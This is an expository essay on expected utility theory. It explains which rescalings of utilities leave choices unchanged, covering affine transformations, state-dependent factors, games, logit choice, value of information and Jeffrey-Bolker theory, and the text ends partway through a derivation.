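# Rescaling utilities: when choices stay the same and when step-by-step updates change them

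## What utility numbers mean

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, ought to choose when it can't be sure what its choices will lead to. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, for how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent should take the option with the highest total. Rescaling utilities means multiplying some or all of them by a positive factor. Some rescalings leave all the agent's choices the same, and others change them. To tell which will do so, we need some idea of what the numbers represent and how anyone could find out that an outcome has utility 5 rather than 500.

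### Outcomes, worlds and prospects

An outcome is a way a choice can turn out, described in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy cocoa or lemonade for the weekend. "Drinking lemonade" can't be given a single number, because lemonade is nicer on a hot day than on a cold one. "Drinking lemonade in hot weather" is a better description, and if the company matters too, the description has to include it. When nothing is left out, the outcome is a possible world, which is one complete way things might be, including how much of value it contains. Choosing a drink doesn't require that much detail, but for an agent that cares how the whole universe turns out, the numbers attach to worlds.

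A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Decision theorists also call prospects lotteries or gambles, and they treat an outcome that is sure to happen as a prospect with a single outcome at probability 1. A preference is a comparison between two prospects, in which the agent either finds one more desirable than the other or is indifferent. Many economists identify preferences with dispositions to choose, while most philosophers take them to be judgements that explain choices, but the arithmetic is the same on both views.

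Here is the arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses a sample lottery with three prizes: the chance of winning $100 is 0.5, the chance of $300 is 0.3, and the chance of $200 is 0.2. Suppose that some agent's utilities for $100, $200 and $300 are 0, 7 and 10. The expected utility of the lottery is

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.4.

If the same agent is offered $170 for certain, and its utility for $170 is 5, it takes the $170 even though the lottery pays $180 on average. This isn't a mistake, because the rule is to maximise average utility, not average winnings. An extra dollar matters less to this agent the more it already has, and its utilities reflect that.

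### Why a ranking is not enough

An obvious objection is that the numbers 0, 7 and 10 are arbitrary. Early in the twentieth century, a group of economists and others, including Vilfredo Pareto, argued this forcefully. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls them the ordinalists and explains their argument. If somebody picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer learns the order of the three drinks. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, but so do 100, 0 and −8, and the ordinalists saw no further fact that could make one set right and the other wrong.

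If utility numbers showed only the order of outcomes, expected utility would be worthless as a guide, because the choice would depend on which numbers somebody happened to write down. Suppose one prospect is an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another is an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first prospect ranks higher. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second average to 5, so the second prospect now ranks higher.

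Choices between sure things reveal only the order in which an agent ranks them. In 1926 Frank Ramsey found a way to learn more by using choices between gambles, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. When an agent accepts a risk of something bad for a chance of something good, its choice shows how much the good outcome matters to it compared with the bad one.

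### Measuring a utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. Suppose we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. We can choose those two numbers freely, but not the utility of Bangkok.

If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, we can find Bangkok's utility by offering the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The agent takes the lottery if the chance of Cardiff is nearly 1, and Bangkok if it is nearly 0. At some chance in between, the agent doesn't mind which it gets, and that chance is Bangkok's utility. If that chance is 3/4, for example, Bangkok's utility is 3/4, which is also the expected utility of the lottery: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. An agent willing to swap Bangkok for a very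 slim chance of Cardiff evidently thinks Bangkok hardly better than Amsterdam, so for that agent Bangkok's utility is close to 0.

The same procedure works for any number of outcomes. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022) apply it to four. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. Each of the other two gets the probability at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. They then set the utility of every lottery to the expected utility of its outcomes.

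An example shows why averaging is the right thing to do at that last step. Suppose a prospect gives an even chance of Bangkok and Amsterdam. The agent regards Bangkok as exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, so we can replace Bangkok with that gamble. The prospect now gives a chance of Cardiff equal to half of 3/4, or 3/8, and otherwise gives Amsterdam. The expected utility of the original prospect is also 3/8. Any other prospect over the three cities reduces in the same way to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative. So on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected utility of a prospect is the chance of the best outcome that the agent would accept in exchange for it, and preferring the higher expected utility means preferring the better chance.

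An outcome can also be better or worse than both of the outcomes that fix the scale, Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Suppose the agent is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and a coin flip between Amsterdam and somewhere new. The new place has utility 2, since half of 2 is 1. In general, if a chance x of the new outcome (and otherwise Amsterdam) is as good as Cardiff for certain, the new outcome has utility 1/x. So if a one-in-a-million chance of something is as good to the agent as Cardiff, that thing has a utility of a million. Outcomes worse than Amsterdam have negative utilities. If a coin flip between Cardiff and a dreadful resort is only as good as Amsterdam, the resort has utility −1.

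### The axioms behind the method

All of this assumes that the balancing chance exists and that the agent is consistent about swaps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences have to be like for the method to succeed. There are four conditions, known as axioms, on preferences among prospects:

- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
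- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A with C as the alternative is at least as good as the same chance of B with C as the alternative.

(Most presentations also assume, sometimes as a fifth axiom, that only the final probabilities matter, so that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is no better or worse than the simple lottery it boils down to.)

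Their theorem, in its version for a finite set of outcomes, is that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if the agent always ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero. An observer can work out the utilities from the agent's preferences among gambles, provided those preferences satisfy the conditions, even if the agent has no numbers in its head and does no calculations.

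Each axiom has critics who doubt that a rational agent must satisfy it. Completeness requires an agent to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and it is not obvious that everybody should be able to. Transitivity is easier to defend. An agent that violates it might trade A for B and B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. It would then have A again but less money, and it could repeat the cycle.

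Many people who insist that no chance of dying, however small, is worth $10 would presumably still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Crossing carries a very small risk of death, so their insistence is hard to take at face value as an objection to continuity. Measuring utility does depend on the axiom, though. If an agent truly would not accept even a tiny chance of some outcome in exchange for an ordinary gain, no probability would make the agent indifferent, and the procedure could not assign that outcome a number.

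Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh explain the case for it with a coin toss that decides whether the agent gets C or chooses between A and B. If the coin has come up for C, the choice makes no difference. Otherwise, the agent should choose whichever of A and B it prefers. So C should not affect the comparison. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published an example that challenges this argument. In one version, with a hundred tickets, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is the same except that the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, leaving 34 tickets worth $2,400 against 33 worth $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 gamble, which violates independence.

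No utility function fits both answers. If u is utility, the first answer requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Some decision theorists conclude that these people are making an error, and others conclude that the axiom is too strong. Either way, someone with these preferences isn't maximising the expectation of any utility for money, so there is no utility function to rescale.

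Outside casinos, people are seldom told the probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit, for example, has to rely on a personal estimate of the weather. In 1954, Leonard Savage addressed this with a longer list of axioms, under which an agent's preferences determine both its probabilities and its utilities. The probabilities are unique, but the utilities are still fixed only after someone chooses a unit and a zero.

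### Unit and zero

The utilities of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff were arbitrary, so we could use 1 and 5 instead. The agent's preferences haven't changed. Bangkok still matches a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so its utility must be three quarters of the way from 1 to 5, which is 4. Each new utility is four times the old one plus one.

Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the size of a degree and in where zero lies, so 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The second number is double the first only in Celsius, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale. The ratio between two steps in temperature, however, is the same on both. 40 degrees Celsius is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, so the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 36 and 18 degrees, also two to one. Stevens (1946), in *On the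 Theory of Scales of Measurement*, named scales of this kind "interval scales", where one can change the unit and move the zero without losing anything, and used Celsius and Fahrenheit as the example.

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Cardiff ÷ Bangkok | (Bangkok − Amsterdam) ÷ (Cardiff − Bangkok) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Second scale | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 3 |

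The holiday utilities also form an interval scale. How many times better Cardiff is than Bangkok depends on the scale, so the question has no answer. The ratio of differences in the last column is 3 whatever the unit and zero, because it equals the odds in a gamble the agent would accept. The agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, which is odds of three to one.

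A utility of zero therefore doesn't mean "worthless" or "neutral", and a negative utility doesn't mean "bad", unless someone adds an assumption that makes it so. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between agents. Two people could agree on every gamble among the three cities, and so have identical utilities on the 0-to-1 scale, even though one is delighted by Cardiff and the other finds it the least bad of three poor options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody can add the two people's utilities together without saying how the scales line up.

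Many changes to the utility numbers leave choices the same, but some don't. Replacing 5 with 10 in the even-chance example reversed the choice even though the order of the outcomes stayed the same, while going from the first holiday scale to the second changed every number without reversing any choice. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, states the general fact behind the holiday example, which is that the ranking of prospects by expected utility stays the same when the values of all the outcomes shift or stretch uniformly. This doesn't guarantee that choices stay the same when an agent, or whoever designs or advises one, changes the numbers for only some outcomes, in only some possible worlds, or halfway through a series of decisions. Which changes to the numbers leave every choice as it was?

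## Which changes of scale leave every choice unchanged

Replacing each of an agent's utilities u with au + b leaves all its choices unchanged, as long as a is greater than 0 and a and b are the same for every outcome. Decision theorists call this a positive affine transformation.

The proof takes two lines. Suppose a prospect has outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its new expected utility is

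p₁(au₁ + b) + p₂(au₂ + b) + …

= a(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …) + b(p₁ + p₂ + …).

The probabilities add up to 1, so the new expected utility is a times the old one, plus b. The same is true of every other prospect, and the larger of two numbers is still the larger after we multiply both by a positive number a and add b to both.

The agent turned down the money lottery because its expected utility, 4.4, was less than the utility of $170, which was 5. With a = 3 and b = 2, the utilities of $100, $170, $200 and $300 become 2, 17, 23 and 32. The lottery's expected utility becomes 15.2, which is still less than 17. The gap between the options grows from 0.6 to 1.8 because the factor multiplies it and the constant cancels. A negative factor would reverse every preference, and a factor of 0 would leave the agent indifferent between everything. The proof assumes that the expected utilities exist, which isn't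 true of some prospects with infinitely many outcomes.

### Why no other change is safe for every choice

Many other changes leave a particular choice the same. The agent prefers an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 to an even chance of 0 and 5, and would still prefer it if the 5 were 5.5. But if the agent might face any gamble over its outcomes, a change that isn't positive affine will alter some choice.

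Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof. Suppose U and V are two utility functions, and ranking prospects by expected utility gives the same order with either one. Pick two outcomes, x and y, with x the better. For any outcome z in between, let λ be the chance of x, with y as the alternative, that is exactly as good as z. Since U gets the agent's preferences right,

λ = (U(z) − U(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)).

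V gets them right too, so it has to make z exactly as good as the same gamble:

V(z) = V(y) + λ(V(x) − V(y)).

Putting the first equation into the second gives V(z) = aU(z) + b, where a is (V(x) − V(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)) and b is V(y) − aU(y). The factor a is positive because both functions are higher at x than at y, and neither a nor b depends on z. A similar argument covers outcomes better than x or worse than y. With Cardiff as x and Amsterdam as y, the formulas recover a = 4 and b = 1 for the two holiday scales.

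Denti proves that a change can't create ties without also reversing a preference, unless the agent ends up indifferent between everything. Suppose we raise Amsterdam from 0 to 0.75, so that it ties with Bangkok, and leave Cardiff at 1. Before the change, the agent preferred Bangkok, at 0.75, to a gamble with a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam, which was worth 0.7. The gamble is now worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925, so the agent prefers it to Bangkok.

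### The outcome that someone forgot

When transforming every utility, it is easy to leave one out. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* (Liron, 2016) describes an agent with utility 3 for vanilla ice cream and 8 for chocolate. The agent prefers a 50% chance of chocolate to vanilla for certain, because half of 8 is 4, which is more than 3. Adding 4 to both utilities, a positive affine transformation with a = 1, makes vanilla 7 and chocolate 12. Half of 12 is 6, which is less than 7, so the agent now seems to prefer vanilla.

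The replies to the puzzle point out that there is a third outcome: the agent gets no ice cream if the 50% chance of chocolate fails. The first calculation implicitly gave this outcome a utility of 0. Adding 4 to every utility raises it to 4, so the gamble is now worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. This is 1 more than the alternative's 7, just as the gamble's original value of 4 was 1 more than the alternative's 3.

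This mistake is hard to spot because it does no harm when we only multiply. Ten times 0 is 0, so someone who leaves "neither" out of the sum gets the right answer after multiplying by 10, but can get the wrong one after adding a constant. In the ice cream case, adding more than 2 to the utilities of the two flavours reverses the choice, while adding less than 2 doesn't. One of the replies suggests avoiding the problem by working only with ratios of differences. The gains from nothing to chocolate and from nothing to vanilla are in the ratio 8 to 3 on both scales.

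### Factors and constants that differ between states

An agent might change only some utilities because it forgot an outcome, but it might also have a reason to do so. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely. Act A has utility 10 in rain and 0 in sun, and act B has utility 0 in rain and 8 in sun.

| Change to the utilities | A in rain | A in sun | B in rain | B in sun | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
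|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Triple everything | 30 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 15 | 12 |
| Add 100 in sun | 10 | 100 | 0 | 108 | 55 | 54 |
| Double in sun only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 5 | 8 |

Adding 100 in sun looks much more drastic than doubling the utilities there, but it makes no difference to the choice, while doubling reverses it. To see why, write the advantage of A over B state by state. It is half of (10 − 0) plus half of (0 − 8), or 5 − 4 = 1. A constant that both acts receive in sun cancels inside the second bracket. A factor multiplies the whole bracket, so doubling makes the advantage 5 − 8 = −3. In general, A stays ahead as long as the factor for sun is less than 1.25 times the factor for rain. (Doubling the sun utilities affects the comparison just as doubling the odds of sun would.)

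Multiplying all the utilities in a decision (a global rescaling) can't change the choice, but multiplying only some of them (a partial rescaling) can. The constants added to utilities can differ from state to state without changing the choice.

This freedom is consistent with the converse, even though adding 100 only in sun isn't a positive affine transformation, because the agent can't choose the weather. If it could choose between doing A in certain rain and doing A in certain sun, it would pick rain before the change, by 10 to 0, and sun after it, by 100 to 10. For the same reason, adding the constant can change which act is chosen if the act affects the weather. Suppose doing B raised the chance of sun to 60%. B would be worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, still less than A's 5. After adding 100 in sun, B would be worth 0.6 × 108 = 64.8 and A 55, so the agent would switch to B.

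### Games

In a game, the other players' moves take the place of the weather. A player's best responses are the strategies that do best for her given the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody could gain by switching alone.

Tewolde and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, give an example with payoffs in dollars. The first player's best responses stay the same if all her payoffs are multiplied by five. They also stay the same if she gets an extra $10 whenever the second player uses his third strategy, because she can't influence whether he uses it. Each player's payoffs can be multiplied by a different factor, since finding a player's best response never involves comparing her payoffs with anyone else's.

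In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) considered all transformations that have a rule for each player and each combination of moves, where the rule calculates the player's new payoff from the old one alone. One rule might take the fifth power of a payoff, another might keep only its sign, and a third might replace it with zero. Tewolde proved that such a transformation preserves the Nash equilibria of every game only if it multiplies each player's payoffs by a positive factor fixed for that player and adds constants that depend only on the other players' moves.

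The argument applies the transformation to particular games. If a player gets the same payoff whatever anyone does, all her strategies are equally good, and they must remain so after the transformation. The rules for her payoffs therefore can't vary with her own move. If instead all the other players always get a payoff of 0, every strategy is a best response for them, so the equilibria are exactly the combinations in which she plays a best response. A transformation that preserves equilibria must then preserve her best responses too. Tewolde uses this to show that each rule is increasing and turns equal steps in payoff into equal steps, regardless of the starting payoff, so it must multiply the payoff by a positive factor and add a constant. The factor must also be the same for all of the opponents' moves, for the same reason that doubling only the sun utilities could change a choice.

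The theorem also depends on the word "every", because in a single game, other changes can leave choices the same. Tewolde and Conitzer discuss a 1996 example due to Liu in which a player has three strategies and her opponent has two.

| Strategy | Old payoff, opponent plays left | Old payoff, opponent plays right | New payoff, opponent plays left | New payoff, opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
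| Top | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Bottom | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With either set of payoffs, top is best if the opponent plays left at least two thirds of the time, middle is best if he does so at most one third of the time, and bottom is best in between. Yet multiplying the old payoffs by a factor and adding constants cannot produce the new ones. In the left column, 0 becomes 2 and 6 stays at 6, which requires a factor of 2/3. The 4 would then have to become about 4.67, and it does not.

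The two sets of payoffs are not interchangeable, because the change kept the best option the same but not the ranking of the others. That ranking matters when the best option is unavailable. Suppose bottom is removed and the opponent plays left 52% of the time. On the old payoffs, top beats middle by 3.12 to 2.88, but on the new ones, middle beats top by 3.44 to 3.12. Tewolde and Conitzer prove that with three or more players, deciding whether two games have the same best responses is co-NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect an efficient general test.

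If a player's factor varies with her opponent's move, her options still stay in the same order against any definite move, because a single factor multiplies all of them. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) contains a proof that equilibria then shift by the reciprocal of the factor. Suppose that rain and sun are the moves of a second player, who wins 1 when the first player picks A in sun or B in rain, and otherwise gets 0. In equilibrium he chooses rain 4/9 of the time, which makes A and B equally good for her. If her sun payoffs double, he chooses sun half as often relative to rain, which raises the share of rain to 8/13, while she still chooses A and B equally often.

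### When even a global factor matters

The proof covers agents that always choose the option with the highest expected utility. Real people make mistakes, though they tend to make fewer when mistakes have worse consequences. Economists often model this with the logit rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ × its expected utility). λ is called the precision, and its inverse is often called the temperature. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always picking the best option.

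Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, point out that adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change the choice probabilities under this rule, but multiplying them by a constant does. With λ = 1 and expected utilities of 5 for A and 4 for the alternative, the agent chooses A about 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both utilities leaves that probability the same, but tripling both raises it to about 95%, even though the agent's preferences among outcomes haven't changed. Wright and Leyton-Brown call this a problem because equally good utility functions for the same person lead to different predictions. They add that the rule makes sense if people play differently when more is at stake.

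The precision λ multiplies utility, so if utilities triple, λ must fall to a third for behaviour to stay the same. In the model of *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023), λ adjusts automatically because it depends on whether the players' repeated adjustments to one another settle down. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant therefore changes the limiting precision but not the players' final choices. Multiplying only one player's payoffs may change those choices, since no single change in precision can undo a factor that applies to only one player.

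If an observer knows that an agent follows the logit rule with λ = 1, the agent's mistakes show how much more it values one option than another. An agent that picks A 73% of the time must value A about 1 unit more than B. If the agent never made mistakes, the observer could learn only that A was better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer rewards from the behaviour of agents that act over many steps. The unit of reward can be determined from logit behaviour with a known λ, but not from perfectly optimal behaviour. However, the unit is only as reliable as the value of λ. An observer who wrongly took λ to be 2 would put the gap between A and B at half a unit.

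Fixed thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent looks at options one at a time and takes the first with an expected utility of at least 4.5, a policy that Herbert Simon named satisficing. If it sees B first, at 4, it moves on and takes A, at 5. If we double every utility but keep the threshold at 4.5, it takes B, which is now at 8. Adding 1 to every utility has the same effect. Another agent might accept any option within 2 units of the best, so it would accept either A or B. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect this agent, because the gaps stay the same, but tripling the utilities widens the gap between A and B to 3 and rules out B. Game theorists use a similar tolerance in an ε-equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by switching. In each case, the agent behaves as before if we convert the threshold or tolerance along with the utilities.

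The utility an agent gives up to get information is easier to overlook. In the weather example, an agent without a forecast does A and expects 5. With a perfect forecast, it would do A in rain and B in sun and expect half of 10 plus half of 8, or 9. The forecast is therefore worth 4, and the agent won't give up 5 units of utility to get it. If we triple the utilities of A and B but leave the 5 unchanged, the forecast is worth 12 and the agent will get it. At any given level of confidence about the weather, the agent still makes the same choice between A and B, but it now sees the forecast first, so it may act differently in the end.

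Replacing u with ku + s, where k is positive, never changes which act is best given the agent's beliefs, but it can change the value of information. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves that the replacement makes information at least as valuable as before, for every source of information and every starting belief, if and only if k is at least 1. An agent's circumstances can also rescale its utilities. Facing the same decision repeatedly has the effect of a larger k, since one piece of information can help every time. Whitmeyer also considers an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, which accepts the same gambles however rich it is. Extra wealth multiplies all of this agent's utilities by a factor below 1. The agent will still pay as much money for information, because the utility of the money shrinks by the same factor. But if learning takes effort, and the effort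 stays as unpleasant as before, the agent will choose to learn less as it gets richer.

### New numbers or new outcomes

There are two ways to double a utility. We could relabel the same sunny picnic from 8 to 16, or we could change the stakes by replacing the picnic with something better that deserves a 16 on the old scale. Relabelling every outcome with the same positive affine transformation leaves every choice unchanged, because the agent has the same preferences among the same outcomes and only the numbers describing them are different. Changing the stakes gives the agent new options, and whether it ranks them in the same order as the old ones depends on its preferences.

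An agent that maximises expected utility still makes the same choices if the new outcomes' utilities are au + b on the old scale, since the two-line proof applies to them as well. Other rules can treat the two cases differently. Goodsell uses a scale of four outcomes called Death, Coal, Cake and Heaven, which we can number −4, −2, 0 and 4. Halving these and adding 1 gives −1, 0, 1 and 3, which are the utilities of Bread, Cake, Pie and Earthly Utopia on the original scale. The gaps between the new outcomes are in the same proportions as the gaps between the old ones.

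Imagine an agent that refuses any risk of an outcome worse than Coal and otherwise maximises expected utility. Offered Coal for certain or an even chance of Death or Heaven, it takes Coal. It will still take Coal if we relabel the outcomes with different numbers, because its rule is defined by Coal itself and not by a number, so it passes the test of relabelling. Now suppose we change the stakes, so that the choice is between Cake for certain and an even chance of Bread or Earthly Utopia. None of these outcomes is worse than Coal, so the agent takes the gamble and fails the test of changed stakes.

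Goodsell argues that decision theorists sometimes infer how gambles should be valued from a theorem about how numbers represent preferences. Kenny Easwaran, for example, starts from the fact that utility has no natural zero or unit and infers that adding a constant to every outcome of a gamble ought to add the same constant to the gamble's value. This conclusion goes beyond the theorem, and Goodsell treats the corresponding principle about replacing outcomes as an additional axiom. Goodsell accepts that axiom, reasoning that it would be odd for anything to matter except probabilities and the relative distances between outcomes.

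The distinction matters in practice because people usually describe stakes in dollars or lives, not utilities. Someone could consistently accept a coin flip to win $200 or lose $100 and refuse one to win $200,000 or lose $100,000. Every dollar amount in the second bet is a thousand times as large, but the utilities of the gains and losses haven't all grown by the same factor, so the invariance proof doesn't apply.

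Letting the size of the stakes matter may be less reasonable when the stakes are moral. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) is about the view that, however small the probability, a chance of enough value is better than a modest amount for certain. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects this must either have rankings that are absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or accept scale dependence, where multiplying all the values in a pair of gambles by the same number can reverse which one is better. Many economists maximise the expectation of a utility that levels off as value increases, and they can accept scale dependence for the same reason that the gambler can refuse the larger coin flip. Wilkinson's objection to scale dependence is most persuasive if each additional happy life adds as much value as the last. A second million dollars matters less to a person who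 already has the first, but it's much less clear that saving a second million people matters less because somebody has already saved a million others.

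## How a factor can move between utility and probability

Expected utility depends only on the product of each world's probability and its utility. So multiplying a world's utilities by k has the same effect as multiplying its probability by k, at least until somebody rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

In the weather example (A has utility 10 in rain, B has 8 in sun), doubling the sun utilities made A worth 5 and B worth 8. If we instead double the probability of sun and leave the utilities alone, the weights are 0.5 for rain and 1 for sun, and the sums are again 5 and 8. These weights add up to 1.5, so we divide both by 1.5 to get probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, which lowers the sums to 3.33 and 5.33. This is a global rescaling, so B is still the better choice. Penalising the probability of very large worlds, or weighting worlds by how many observers they contain, therefore changes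 choices in the same way as applying the same factor to those worlds' utilities.

Option traders move factors from utility to probability every day. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, but an extra dollar matters twice as much to investors in a slump. Traders include that factor of two in the probabilities, which become 1/3 for the boom and 2/3 for the slump, and then price assets by their average payout. Ignoring interest, an asset that pays $3 in a slump and nothing in a boom costs $2. Traders call the new numbers risk-neutral probabilities. The slump is still 50% likely, so these numbers aren't a forecast.

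*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a general method for this exchange. We can replace the agent's probabilities with any others that give every possible state some chance, as long as we multiply the utilities in each state by its old probability divided by its new one. For example, to make the agent 90% sure of rain, we multiply the rain utilities by 5/9, so A is worth 5.56 in rain, and the sun utilities by 5, so B is worth 40 in sun. The expected utilities are still 0.9 × 5.56 = 5 for A and 0.1 × 40 = 4 for B.

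This is consistent with Savage's theorem, which makes an agent's probabilities unique under the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. The exchange breaks that assumption, since an outcome that had utility 8 in every state now has 4.44 in rain and 40 in sun. If we allow utilities to vary with the state, we can no longer infer from the agent's choices how likely it thinks rain is.

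Moving a factor from utility to probability can change the agent's choice when acts affect the probabilities, because the new weights may not have the same total for every option. Suppose again that choosing B raises the chance of sun to 60%, and that B's utility in sun is 4.3 instead of 8. Doubling the sun utilities makes A worth 5 and B worth 0.6 × 8.6 = 5.16, so the agent picks B. Doubling the weight of sun produces the same two sums, but the weights now total 1.5 under A and 1.6 under B. Dividing each sum by its own total gives 3.33 for A and 3.23 for B, so the agent picks A.

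### Evidence as a common factor

Conditioning, the standard way to learn from evidence, involves a division of this kind. The agent drops the worlds that the evidence rules out and divides the probability of each remaining world by the probability it had given to the evidence beforehand.

Suppose three worlds have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Act A has utilities 4, 0 and 10 in them, and act B has 0, 8 and 0. At first A is ahead, by 4 to 2.4. Then the agent learns that the third world isn't the real one. Without any rescaling, A drops to 2 and B stays at 2.4, so the agent switches to B. Dividing the two surviving probabilities by 0.8 raises the sums to 2.5 and 3, which makes no difference to the choice. Losing the third world changed the agent's mind, and an agent that never bothered to make its probabilities sum to 1 would have switched too. (As before, this requires that the acts themselves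 don't affect how likely the evidence is.)

Most evidence is more probable in some worlds than in others, without ruling any out entirely. The agent multiplies each world's probability by the probability of the evidence in that world. Suppose a barometer gives a reading that occurs on a tenth of rainy days and a tenth of sunny days. The weights for rain and sun both fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and rescaling returns them to 0.5, so the reading correctly leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged.

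Suppose the agent updates only the rain hypothesis. Rain falls to 0.05 while sun stays at 0.5, so the agent acts as if sun were ten times as likely as rain. Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, A is worth 0.91 and B is worth 7.27. The agent switches to B because of a reading that had nothing to do with the weather. Dividing all the rain utilities by ten would have had the same effect. This mistake is easy to make when one hypothesis makes definite predictions and the other is vague, like "none of the above", because people tend not to work out how probable the evidence was under the vague one. The vague hypothesis then gains more when the evidence is more surprising under the definite one.

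### Probability and desirability of the same proposition

In the weather example we could keep probabilities and utilities apart because states had probabilities and outcomes had utilities. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, assigns both to propositions. Bolker (1967) supplied the theorems in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, and Broome (1990) explained the theory to economists in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*.

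One of Savage's examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome's complaint is that a swim isn't really the end of the matter, because the swimmer may get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may drown. How much you want the swim depends on how likely you think these things are. In Jeffrey's theory, "I have a refreshing swim with friends" is a set of possible worlds, some with cramp and some without, and its utility (Jeffrey's word is desirability) is an average over them. If a swim with cramp has utility −20, a swim without it has 10, and the chance of cramp is 10%, then the swim has utility 7. In general, if A and B can't both be true,

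U(A or B) = (P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

We write Q(A) for the product P(A) × U(A), so utility is Q divided by P. Both P and Q add when we join mutually exclusive propositions with "or".

Bolker's axioms require less of the agent than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The main one is that "A or B" must rank between A and B. Another lets us compare probabilities. Take two equally desirable propositions that exclude each other, and join each to a third that is better or worse. If the two combinations are equally desirable, the original two are equally probable, and the axiom requires the result to be the same whichever third proposition we use. The agent never has to rank a gamble in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage, since coins don't control the weather and it is odd to need an opinion about a world where they do.

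Less data about preferences means less information about what lies behind them. According to Bolker's uniqueness theorem, a new pair P′ and Q′ represents the same preferences as P and Q exactly when

Q′ = aQ + bP

P′ = cQ + dP

for some numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. The quantity ad − bc has to be positive, the new probabilities have to sum to 1, and every proposition that isn't a contradiction has to have a new probability above 0. Dividing the first line by the second gives the new utilities:

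U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d).

Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation. It changes the probabilities along with the utilities unless c is 0, in which case it only multiplies the utilities by a positive number and adds a constant.

To check that the ranking survives, subtract the new utility of B from the new utility of A. The difference works out as

(ad − bc)(U(A) − U(B)) / ((cU(A) + d)(cU(B) + d)).

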